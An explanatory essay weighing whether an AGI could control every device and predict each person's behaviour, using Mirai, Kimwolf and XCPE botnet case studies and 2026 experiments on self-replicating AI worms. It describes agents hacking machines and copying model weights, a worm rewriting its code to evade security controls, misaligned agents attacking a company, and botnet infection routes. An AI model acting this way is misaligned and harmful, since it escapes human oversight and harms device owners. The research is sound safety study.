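# Could an AGI connect to every device and predict what each person thinks and does?

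## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that could do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a capable person. Researchers disagree on its exact definition and on how close existing systems come to meeting one. One claim about AGI is that it could gain access to every network and every device on it, from phones and servers to cameras, cars and satellites, and then use what those devices record to predict what each person will think and do. Access here means being able to run commands on a device or read its data, which is more than being able to send it a message.

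Access to devices and accurate prediction can each exist without the other. An intruder could control every phone in a country and still be bad at predicting what the owners think and do, while a shop can predict some of its customers' purchases quite well from its own records without breaking into any device.

### Who claims what

The best-known recent statement about access comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, and a botnet is a set of hijacked devices under common control. He was describing a swarm as misaligned as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face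 in July 2026, but more capable, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, going by the Los Angeles Times' report *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), so his window runs from March to September 2027. He warned that a swarm could do this but did not forecast that one will, and the passage does not discuss anyone's thoughts.

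Security specialists objected within days, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. One of them, Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

An older version of the claim about access comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes "cognitive superpowers" that a machine far more intelligent than people might have. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarizes these superpowers and describes the hacking one as the ability to "hack into human-built software across the world". Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous without superpowers, because systems about as able as people could win by outnumbering them. In one of his scenarios, they infiltrate computer systems worldwide until they can "disable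 or control most others' equipment". This is weaker than the claim about every device, since it covers only most equipment, some of which might be disabled rather than controlled. Karnofsky is asking whether AI could defeat humanity, which wouldn't require access to every device. So is Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he counts hacking as one of several advantages of AI systems, along with persuasion, robots and new weapons.

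The closest match to the half of the claim about people is a passage on surveillance in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that sufficiently powerful AI could probably be used to "compromise any computer system in the world". Its user could then read and understand all electronic communications, and face-to-face conversations too, given enough recording devices. He thought it might be "frighteningly plausible" to produce a complete list of the people who disagree with a government, including those who never show it openly in what they say or do. In a footnote, he limits his worry about computers to the case where one country has the world's most powerful AI and others cannot defend themselves. In general, he thinks attack and defence may be better balanced in computing than in biological weapons.

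That is a strong claim about opinions, but it has little bearing on what any one person will do on a given day. It is also a claim about *any* computer, which is weaker than a claim about every computer at once, because a system that can break into any one computer has not necessarily broken into all of them and may not be able to monitor them all simultaneously. None of these works contains the strong form of the claim, in which one system controls all devices and predicts what every individual thinks and does. The idea of a single networked mind dates back to at least 1995, when Robert Epstein, founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, predicted that people would one day deal with a "world mind", according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He meant AI systems in constant contact with each other, and his prediction did not involve other people's devices.

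In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, the opening part of the January essay, Amodei describes a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It works alone for days or weeks at a time. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though Amodei adds that the system may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond. This description is convenient for testing the claim because we can assume the intelligence and ask which obstacles it could not overcome.

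### The steps

Dhamani's question has no single answer, because the claim is a chain. To foresee a person's behaviour by way of that person's devices, an AI system would have to do all of this:

1. Send data to the device, over whatever cable or radio link leads to it, or on something that a person carries in.
2. Run code on the device against the owner's wishes, or otherwise get at its data.
3. Keep that access through restarts, updates and the owner's attempts to end it.
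4. Find enough computing power to run the AI model, and go on having it.
5. Collect the data, which means moving them to a place where the model can process them before anybody stops the transfer.
6. Infer the person's present state (an opinion, a mood, a plan) from records of its outward signs.
7. Predict the next act, which also depends on events that have not happened yet.

If any step fails for a given person, the whole chain fails for that person. If each of the seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Real steps are not independent, which can favour the attacker because a single flaw may open millions of identical devices at once. Even so, reaching every device is hard, since a 99.9% success rate across ten billion devices still misses ten million.

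An AI swarm needs substantial computing power, while an ordinary botnet needs hardly any. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its owner little to keep going, whereas an AI swarm needs models and the hardware to run them. A model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, fills about 100 gigabytes of memory, and a cheap home router has less than a hundredth of that. A hijacked router can still run a small program that follows commands, but the model that issues them has to run on other machines, which the swarm must rent, steal or already occupy.

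Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running it takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The hardware used for training could then supply 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. With the world population of 7.9 billion that he used, 300 million copies would be one for every 26 people. Both inputs are assumptions about a future system, so the result shows only that computing power alone doesn't make close attention to everybody absurd, provided that the system is given the largest cluster of computers in the world.

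Disabling a network is different from controlling it. An attacker can disable a network by flooding it with traffic or wiping its routers' software, without reading any messages. To control it, the attacker needs the devices to keep working and carry out commands, and the owners must fail to notice the intrusion or fail to end it. An AI system that disables a network may also cut off its own access to everything behind it. Karnofsky's wording covers both outcomes. Amodei's persistent botnet means control, though outages could cause much of the damage he has in mind. Only control would help an AGI predict what people think and do, because disabled devices can't record data.

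### How data reach a device

The internet moves data in small packets, each carrying the numerical address (IP address) of the machine that should receive it. Routers, which join networks together, read the address and pass the packet along until it arrives. The older address scheme, IPv4, has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, and one computer with a fast connection can send a test packet to nearly all of them in under an hour. The newer scheme, IPv6, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try one by one, so an attacker has to learn which ones are in use from other records.

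Most household devices have no public IPv4 address. They share the address of the home router, which keeps a table of the exchanges that devices inside have started. The router uses this table to send each reply to the right device, and it normally drops unrequested packets because the table has no entry for them. A firewall is designed to filter packets, letting them through or blocking them according to rules. Companies also put firewalls between the parts of their own networks.

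So an outsider usually cannot start an exchange with a laptop at home. But the laptop starts thousands of exchanges a day to fetch web pages, mail and updates, and an attacker can hide something harmful in what it fetches. The router itself has a public address, and an owner may have opened a path to a camera in order to watch it from work. Other machines have an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside, so a person or an object has to carry the data across.

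Arrival is only the start. Every website sends packets to its readers' laptops, and this does not entitle it to read their files.

### Passwords, encryption and flaws

Passwords are one way to control whose commands a device accepts. How much protection they give depends on how an attacker can test guesses. Eight random lower-case letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion. An attacker who has stolen a scrambled copy of the password and can test ten billion guesses per second on his own hardware can try them all in 21 seconds. At a login page that accepts ten guesses an hour, trying them all would take more than two million years. An attacker doesn't need to guess a factory-set password that thousands of devices share.

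Encryption turns data into a form that nobody can read without a key, which is a long secret number. A common key length is 128 bits, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Trying them all at a trillion keys per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Greater intelligence would not reduce the number of keys, but it might find a shortcut through the encryption method itself. Nobody has proved that the widely used methods have no shortcut, though researchers have searched for decades without finding a practical one. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the receiver's devices can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it sees who wrote to whom, when and how much, but not the text. The text is readable on those two devices, so the claim that an AGI could read everybody's messages depends heavily on the claim that it could get into their devices.

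That leaves vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, hardware or settings that let someone do what the owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that fixes the flaw. Somebody may know of a vulnerability for years before anyone writes an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has a patch. A patch protects only the devices that install it, and it helps attackers break into the rest, because they can compare the old software with the new to see what the maker repaired. Devices whose maker has stopped issuing patches stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. An exploit that works without any action by the user can also spread a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from device to device.

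More intelligence helps both attackers and manufacturers find vulnerabilities faster. It does much less to speed up the installation of fixes, because a hospital may be able to restart its scanners only on Sundays, and an owner may have forgotten that a camera exists. Many devices could therefore remain vulnerable even if both sides find flaws quickly, and how many depends as much on maintenance as on intelligence.

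### What counts as a good prediction

The second half of the claim, predicting what each person thinks and does, relies on digital traces, the records that people leave by using devices and services, such as likes, messages, purchases and locations. Suppose a model has learned from the phone records of many people to predict how many hours each will exercise in the coming week. Researchers then test it on held-out data, which here means data from five people that they kept out of its training. Without held-out data, a model could score well by storing the answers.

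| Person | Actual hours | Predicted hours | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| David | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Emma | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The model needs something to beat. A baseline is the score of a simple prediction, here the guess that everyone will exercise for the average of 4 hours. The usual way to compare the two is to square each error and add up the squares. The baseline's errors give 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40, and the model's give 1 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 1 = 20. R² is the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for:

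R² = 1 − (model's squared errors ÷ baseline's squared errors) = 1 − 20/40 = 0.5

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts no better than guessing the average scores 0. On held-out data, a bad model can score below 0.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the actual and predicted hours is 0.71. Its square is 0.5, the same as R² in this example, and in general R² cannot be higher than the squared correlation. So if a study reports only a correlation of 0.3, its predictions account for at most 9% of the differences between people.

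For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the positive outcome is "more than five hours", David and Emma are positive and the other three are negative, which makes six positive-negative pairs. The model ranks Emma above all three of the others and David above Ana only, so it gets four of the six pairs right and its AUC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

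The claim is about each individual, and a model can score well across a group while its forecasts for particular members are badly wrong. An R² of 0.5 would be a very good result for most human behaviour, but the model predicts that Ben exercises more than David, when David exercises three times as much as Ben.

When the trait a system looks for is rare, even an accurate system can wrongly flag many people, and this problem applies to the list of dissenters that Amodei imagines. In a country of 100 million people where one million secretly oppose the government, a system that classifies 99% of each group correctly would find 990,000 of the opponents. It would also flag 1% of the 99 million others, which is another 990,000 people, so half of the list would be wrong. A government willing to punish innocent people could still use the list, so this kind of surveillance can do great harm long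 before it is accurate.

### Three kinds of limit

To judge a claim about AGI from an attack that stopped short or a prediction that failed, we need to know whether more intelligence would have changed the outcome. Some limits are physical or mathematical. A signal cannot travel faster than light, and being smarter does not reduce the 2¹²⁸ possible keys an attacker may have to try. Prediction has such limits too. If two people have identical records but act differently, a system that sees only the records must make the same forecast for both, so a definite forecast will be wrong for at least one of them. Better reasoning about the same records cannot fix this, though better data might distinguish the two people, if such data exist.

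Other limits are matters of cost and time. Compressed speech takes about 16 kilobits per second, so recording everything that everyone says, with a microphone left on all day for each of eight billion people, would produce about 170 megabytes per person and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ bytes in total. That would fill roughly 70,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes every day. This is physically possible, but somebody has to build and power the storage, and phones that upload sound all day run down their batteries and draw attention. An AGI could reduce the storage and power needed by having software on the phone turn the speech into text, which is more than a hundred times smaller, and send only that. It would still need some of both, and even an AI model that reasons a hundred times faster than a person has to wait until the owner switches the phone on.

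The remaining limits are only limits of today's engineering. For example, an exploit may work on one model of phone and crash the next, or an AI agent may lose track of a long task. A system of the kind Amodei describes should remove many of these limits, so it would be a mistake to be reassured by them.

Sorting a limit into one of these kinds is a judgement based on present knowledge, and it can turn out wrong. Much of the encryption that protects web traffic and payments has relied on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, which would take ordinary computers longer than the age of the universe by any known method. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. The protection could therefore fail if someone builds one before device owners switch to other encryption methods.

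## Household devices: the Mirai and Kimwolf botnets

The internet of things (IoT) consists of connected objects such as cameras, TV boxes, routers and appliances. Many of these devices have weak protection and owners who rarely think about them, so they are a sensible place to start testing the claim that an AGI could connect to every device. Two botnets, Mirai in 2016 and Kimwolf, which appeared in August 2025, show how many of them attackers have captured. Neither relied on AI or needed a sophisticated exploit to get started.

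### Mirai

Mirai was a worm that spread by logging in to other devices. An infected device tried random IPv4 addresses until another device answered, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, most of them factory settings. If one worked, the infected device sent the address to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic sent to 4.7 million unused IP addresses, which should receive almost no legitimate traffic. Mirai's test packets had a quirk that distinguished them from other traffic. On 1 August 2016, after a two-hour preliminary scan from a single address, 834 devices began searching for others to infect within one minute. The number reached 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. It initially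 doubled about every 75 minutes, which is slow for a worm. Infections by Blaster, an earlier worm that attacked Windows computers, doubled every nine minutes.

The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Over seven months, the researchers saw Mirai's packets from 55.4 million IP addresses, roughly 90 times the peak number of devices. Internet providers keep giving households new addresses, so counting addresses can greatly exaggerate a botnet's size. The researchers therefore counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour.

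Mirai's operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. On 21 September 2016 they sent 623 gigabits per second at Krebs on Security, the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs. A month later an attack on Dyn, a company that translated website names into IP addresses, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the attacker was targeting Sony's PlayStation network, and that the other sites were affected only because they also used Dyn. Only 71% of the addresses in a sample from the attack matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may have taken part.

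The attackers disabled part of the internet with a few hundred thousand of its weakest devices, and they never gained access to the sites that went down.

### Why a worm stops growing

A simple equation describes the growth of a worm that picks its targets at random. Let N be the number of devices that the worm can both reach and infect, and I the number that it has infected so far. At first almost every suitable device is still free, and each infected device finds new victims at some rate r. Later, more and more of the suitable devices already have the worm, and only the share 1 − I/N is left to find:

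dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/N)

This is the logistic growth equation. The left side is the number of new infections per hour, and it falls to zero when I reaches N. If the worm starts with I₀ devices, the number after t hours is

I(t) = N ÷ (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

The last term shrinks towards zero as time passes, so I approaches N and never exceeds it. A doubling time of 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours, gives r = ln 2 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.55 per hour. With N = 250,000 and a start of 11,000 devices, the equation gives about 230,000 infections after ten hours. A worm that spreads twice as fast reaches that number in five hours, but it still can't infect more than N devices.

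Mirai was much slower than this, with 64,500 devices after 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several reasons, including slow devices, the small number of passwords it tried and a possible bottleneck at the server that installed the malware. N also changed, because the operators kept adding passwords. So the equation predicts Mirai's timing poorly, but it separates two ways more intelligence might help an attacker. Searching more efficiently raises r, so the botnet reaches the same ceiling sooner. To raise the ceiling, the attacker has to find another vulnerability or another route to the devices.

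Mirai peaked in November 2016, after one group of operators added an exploit for a remote-management function in home routers. The exploit gave them access to devices that the password list had not. Infections jumped to 600,000 within days, and the attack caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, and the number of infections fell again.

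### Kimwolf

Nine years later, Kimwolf infected devices that Mirai's method could not reach. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the security firm Synthient, put the botnet's size at more than 2 million devices, while the Chinese firm XLab estimated at least 1.8 million. Most were off-brand Android TV boxes, and some were digital photo frames. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the boxes cost $40 to $400, were available on the Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart sites, and often came with a promise of free streaming of channels that normally require a subscription.

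The boxes were vulnerable to attack when sold, for two reasons. Android has a debugging function that gives engineers full control of a device during manufacture and testing. The makers of these boxes left it on without a password, so any other device on the same home network could take control of the box. Many boxes also came with software that rents out the household's internet connection. Residential proxy services sell these connections to customers who want their traffic to appear to come from an ordinary home.

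A home router would normally have blocked outside access to the debugging function, but the rental software had itself opened a connection to the proxy service, so the router let that traffic through. The proxy services were supposed to connect their customers only to the public internet. Several failed to block requests to the home network, and Kimwolf's operators exploited this to reach the TV boxes from inside. Synthient examined Android devices connected to IPIDEA, a Chinese company thought to run the largest of these services, and found that two-thirds required no password.

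Guests can also bring the rental software into a home on their phones. Krebs on Security describes a guest who joins the household Wi-Fi with a phone running a free app that rents out its connection. By the time the guest leaves, the hosts' photo frame and TV box may be part of the botnet, even though the hosts never exposed either to the internet.

Kimwolf's operators made money by renting out connections, installing other companies' apps for a fee and selling denial-of-service attacks. Synthient cites a peak of 29.7 terabits per second for these attacks, almost 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's website. None of this required the operators to learn anything about the people watching the televisions. An AI swarm would probably also find such boxes most useful as relays that hide where its traffic comes from, since they are far too small to run a large AI model.

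### Kimwolf's share of all devices

The market research firm IoT Analytics estimates that 21.1 billion IoT devices were online at the end of 2025, 45% of them in companies. Kimwolf's 2 million devices are 0.0095% of that total, or about one in 10,500. But the total depends heavily on how IoT devices are defined. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gives a 2025 total of just over 4 billion connections, which would make Kimwolf's share about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

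A later case was larger. In November 2026, Google and several partners shut down XCPE, a botnet of 1.3 million TV boxes. People involved expected the shutdown to also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Together these total 11.3 million devices, or 0.05% of the larger total and 0.3% of the smaller one.

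Even the higher figure is far short of every device. But these shares count only the devices that particular criminals took, and criminals have no reason to take everything. Once a botnet is big enough to flood any target and its operators have more home connections than they can rent out, another million devices bring in little money. The share that a determined attacker could capture must be larger, but we can't calculate it from these figures.

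### What kept the rest out

Neither botnet could reach most devices. Mirai could infect only devices that accepted logins from the open internet, which excluded nearly everything behind a home router. Kimwolf could get behind the router, but only in homes where something was already renting out the internet connection. IPIDEA fixed the vulnerability on 28 December 2025, eleven days after Brundage had warned it. By then Synthient had found about 6 million vulnerable IP addresses. But it was also seeing Kimwolf's 2 million devices use about 12 million addresses a week, so the number of vulnerable devices may have been well below 6 million, and Kimwolf may have already infected nearly all the devices it could.

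Differences between devices also limited both botnets. A password list or an exploit works on only some makes, and Mirai's victims came largely from a handful of manufacturers. Its many operators adapted the code by hand to attack more targets. This looks like an engineering limit that a capable AI system could do a lot to remove by studying thousands of device models and writing a suitable attack for each, though it would still need a way to reach the devices.

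Rival criminals competed for the same devices. Mirai blocked the route it had used to get into a device and shut down competing malware there. After its author published the source code in September 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers, and some operators used Mirai to attack the servers of others. This competition limits the size of each botnet but does not make the devices safer, and an attacker better than all the others could push its rivals out.

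Takedowns have had mixed results. Authorities usually go after the control servers, because a hijacked device that receives no commands is of little use to the hijacker. After one such attempt, Brundage saw Kimwolf grow back from almost nothing to 2 million devices within a couple of days, because the boxes were still as vulnerable as before. Authorities seized its infrastructure in March 2026 and an arrest followed in May, but *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reported that a new version had been running since February. This version looks up its control servers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. Police cannot seize the ledger as they would a server, because thousands of computers store identical copies of it.

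With XCPE, the attacker did not have to break in. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accuses the manufacturer, Videostrong, of building the malware and running the botnet for profit. A maker can put any program on all its products before they leave the factory, and often afterwards through updates. An AI system that gained control of a large maker's update servers could in principle reach that maker's whole range at once, despite differences in hardware. This seems a more plausible way to reach very large numbers of devices than attacking homes one by one. However, a single researcher who takes one device apart can expose all the others.

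### Cleaning up infected homes

To keep control of a device, an attacker also has to withstand the owner's attempts to repair it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested what happens when an internet provider intervenes. They worked with a European provider with several million customers, which received daily reports of Mirai infections in its network. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 customers, limiting their connections to 41 permitted websites and showing them a page that explained the infection and what to do about it. Another 40 got the same explanation by email only, and 43 were told nothing for two weeks.

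| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai returned for another 21 days. Quarantine did better than no notice, by a margin that would arise by chance less than 4% of the time, while email made no detectable difference. Because the groups were so small, the percentages could easily be off by several points.

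The 74% in the group that heard nothing is harder to explain. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which accounts for part of it, but leaves the factory password in place. When the researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online, attackers captured six of them again within an hour on average. If an owner restarted a device every 66 hours and attackers recaptured it within an hour, it would be infected more than 98% of the time. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only 5 showed signs of Mirai again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations but found none satisfactory.

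Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not remove malware from a camera. But around 40% disconnected a device, which works. In the growth equation, disconnecting the camera lowers N, whereas restarting it lowers I only for a while.

The 92% figure may not hold everywhere. The provider's reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers found by other means. Quarantine also leads to help desk calls and angry customers, so providers have little incentive to use it widely. Mirai was detectable because it constantly searched for new victims. A botnet whose controller kept it quiet would not show up in such reports, so the owners of infected devices would not be quarantined. Kimwolf is also harder to remove than Mirai, and Synthient advises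 people to wipe or destroy infected TV boxes.

### Why cheap devices stay open, and what the law requires

After the 2016 attacks, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared such devices with phones. Phone makers employ teams of engineers to find flaws and send out patches, and people replace their phones every few years. Makers of cheap cameras and video recorders earn too little on each device to pay for such a team, and may have no way to send out patches. Owners keep these devices for a decade. Schneier argued that the market wouldn't correct this, because the harm falls on whoever the botnet attacks, and neither the buyer nor the seller has to pay for it.

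TV boxes still fit this description. The Superbox sold for about $400 and was advertised as offering more than 2,200 streaming and pay-per-view services without a monthly bill, according to Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025). Buyers who get the films they wanted have little reason to check what else the box is doing.

Governments have begun to make manufacturers responsible for securing their devices. Since 29 April 2024 the United Kingdom has banned the sale of connected consumer products that share a default password. Manufacturers must also tell buyers how long they will provide security updates and give people a way to report flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027 new products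 must have secure default settings and receive security updates, in most cases for at least five years.

The British ban addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited, but botnet counts are a poor measure of how well the ban works. Kimwolf grew to 2 million devices after the ban took effect, though mostly in countries where the ban does not apply, such as Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. It mainly got in through a debugging function that had no password, which a ban on shared passwords may not cover. The European requirement of secure default settings should cover it, if authorities can enforce the rule against sellers of unbranded imports. Most of the European Act's duties will not apply to devices sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so many open devices could remain in use well into the 2030s.

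## Self-spreading AI: the worm experiments of 2026

Mirai and Kimwolf could capture a device only if a person had already prepared a way into it. A worm that carries an AI model could work out an attack for each device it reaches, and would need no operator. On the open internet, such a worm could become the persistent botnet that Amodei warned about. In 2026, three groups of researchers built such worms, or parts of them, and ran them on closed test networks.

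An AI model is mostly a large file of weights, or parameters. A harness is an ordinary program that gives the model the current state of the task and runs the commands the model writes. To spread, the model has to break into another machine, copy the weights and harness to it, and start the model there. The new copy then has to do the same to the next machine.

Earlier models could not do all of this. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven leading models on the component skills. They did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The institute warned that a model that passed every component test might still fail at the whole sequence.

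### Palisade Research: copying weights to hacked machines

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, reported in May 2026 that AI agents had completed every step of hacking into another machine and copying themselves onto it. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a web application on the machine, extract login details and set up an inference server there with copies of the weights, the harness and its own instructions. A successful copy could then attack another machine. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the group knows of no earlier documented case of an AI model replicating itself through hacking.

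Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, less than a quarter of the size, reached 33% while running on a single data-centre chip. Among the leading commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%.

But Opus 4.6 copied the weights of a Qwen model rather than its own, because Anthropic doesn't publish Opus's weights. The next generation of such a worm would therefore be a Qwen model and would presumably succeed about as often as Qwen models do.

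A worm can keep spreading even if most of its attacks fail. It grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy has to attack four machines to average more than one (4 × 0.33 = 1.32), and at 6% it has to attack 17. So the success rate matters less than how many vulnerable machines a copy can find and how many failed attacks it can make before anyone notices.

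Landymore reported in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks we are close to a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". The experiment does not support this by itself, because few of the world's devices could run the models that Palisade tested. At one byte per parameter, the smaller Qwen model needs 27 gigabytes of memory. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar kinds of attack.

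### A worm in a network of 33 machines

A worm can spread to small devices without running a model on each of them. In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, described such a worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They tested it in an isolated virtual network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and IoT devices. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. On other machines it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a captured GPU elsewhere. If that GPU failed, the harness switched to another, so the worm could survive the loss of any single machine.

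The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average it found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the 33 machines on the network. The researchers also report that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3 vulnerabilities, and 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long. The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average, which is about 30 times slower than Mirai at its start.

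The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training had ended, by reading the published security advisories during the attack. Older worms have a fixed set of exploits, so patching those flaws stops them. This worm could add exploits for new flaws as they became public, which leaves owners less time to install patches.

Much of the worm's competence came from its human designers. Models of this size tend to repeat attacks that have already failed, lose track of their connections and write faulty code. The harness therefore divided the work into eight phases and checked at the end of each one that the model had met that phase's goal. It also kept a record of failures and supplied technical facts that the model lacked. A more capable model would probably need less of this help, so these weaknesses could disappear.

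The network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one exploitable vulnerability, and none ran software that detects or fights intruders. The first copy could also use GPUs outside the network, which represented machines the worm had captured earlier. If only one machine in twenty were vulnerable and the worm did equally well on those, it would reach about 3% of a network. It might do worse, because it would waste time on machines it couldn't enter and set off alarms there. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide, so a criminal version could be harder to find.

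Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around the machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Guan and colleagues concluded that no safeguard inside a captured machine is reliable, and they placed all their containment outside the virtual machines. An off switch in the worm's own code could fail in the same way.

### Anthropic's TV boxes

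Guan's worm depended on machines with GPUs, which TV boxes and cameras do not have. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which explores whether a worm could run on household devices alone. They work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They tested parts of such a worm separately and did not release a complete one on real household devices.

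In one test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a single model among them, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model would fill 13 gigabytes, while each box had at most 4 gigabytes of memory. Each box therefore held part of the model and exchanged intermediate results with the others. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly one word every three and a half seconds.

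Another test measured how well a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. The nine included small Nvidia boards, Macs, servers and specialised AI chips. According to Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the model's success rate at this task rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation left notes for the next. A worm could improve in this way as it spreads, without any change to its weights.

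The most complete test used eight Android devices emulated in software on Google's cloud servers. An agent had to move from one to the next, transfer files and start a model on each. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the agent reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundredth as many parameters, on the emulated devices rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so the researchers ran it on a separate server. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The break-in was trivial because the researchers had left Android's debugging function open without a password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers treat their result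 as an upper bound for this reason.

Saxton also ran a model with 1 billion parameters at home, on the small computer that controls his lights. The computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, and the model wrote about 13 tokens per second, faster than he could read. He gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, but it still produced a command to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. It passed six of his eight checks. A version with 4 billion parameters did not fit in the free memory. This was one evening's test of one model, but it illustrates the problem for a worm on cheap devices, which don't have enough memory to run a reliable model.

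### The computing power of two million boxes

Zhou and Freeman estimated how much AI a botnet of Kimwolf's size could run. At 15 boxes per copy, 2 million boxes hold

2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

of the 26-billion-parameter model. If each writes 0.39 tokens per second, all of them together write about 52,000 per second. By their estimate, this equals the output of at most about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. One H100 is therefore worth about 50,000 TV boxes, and a standard server with eight of them is worth 400,000.

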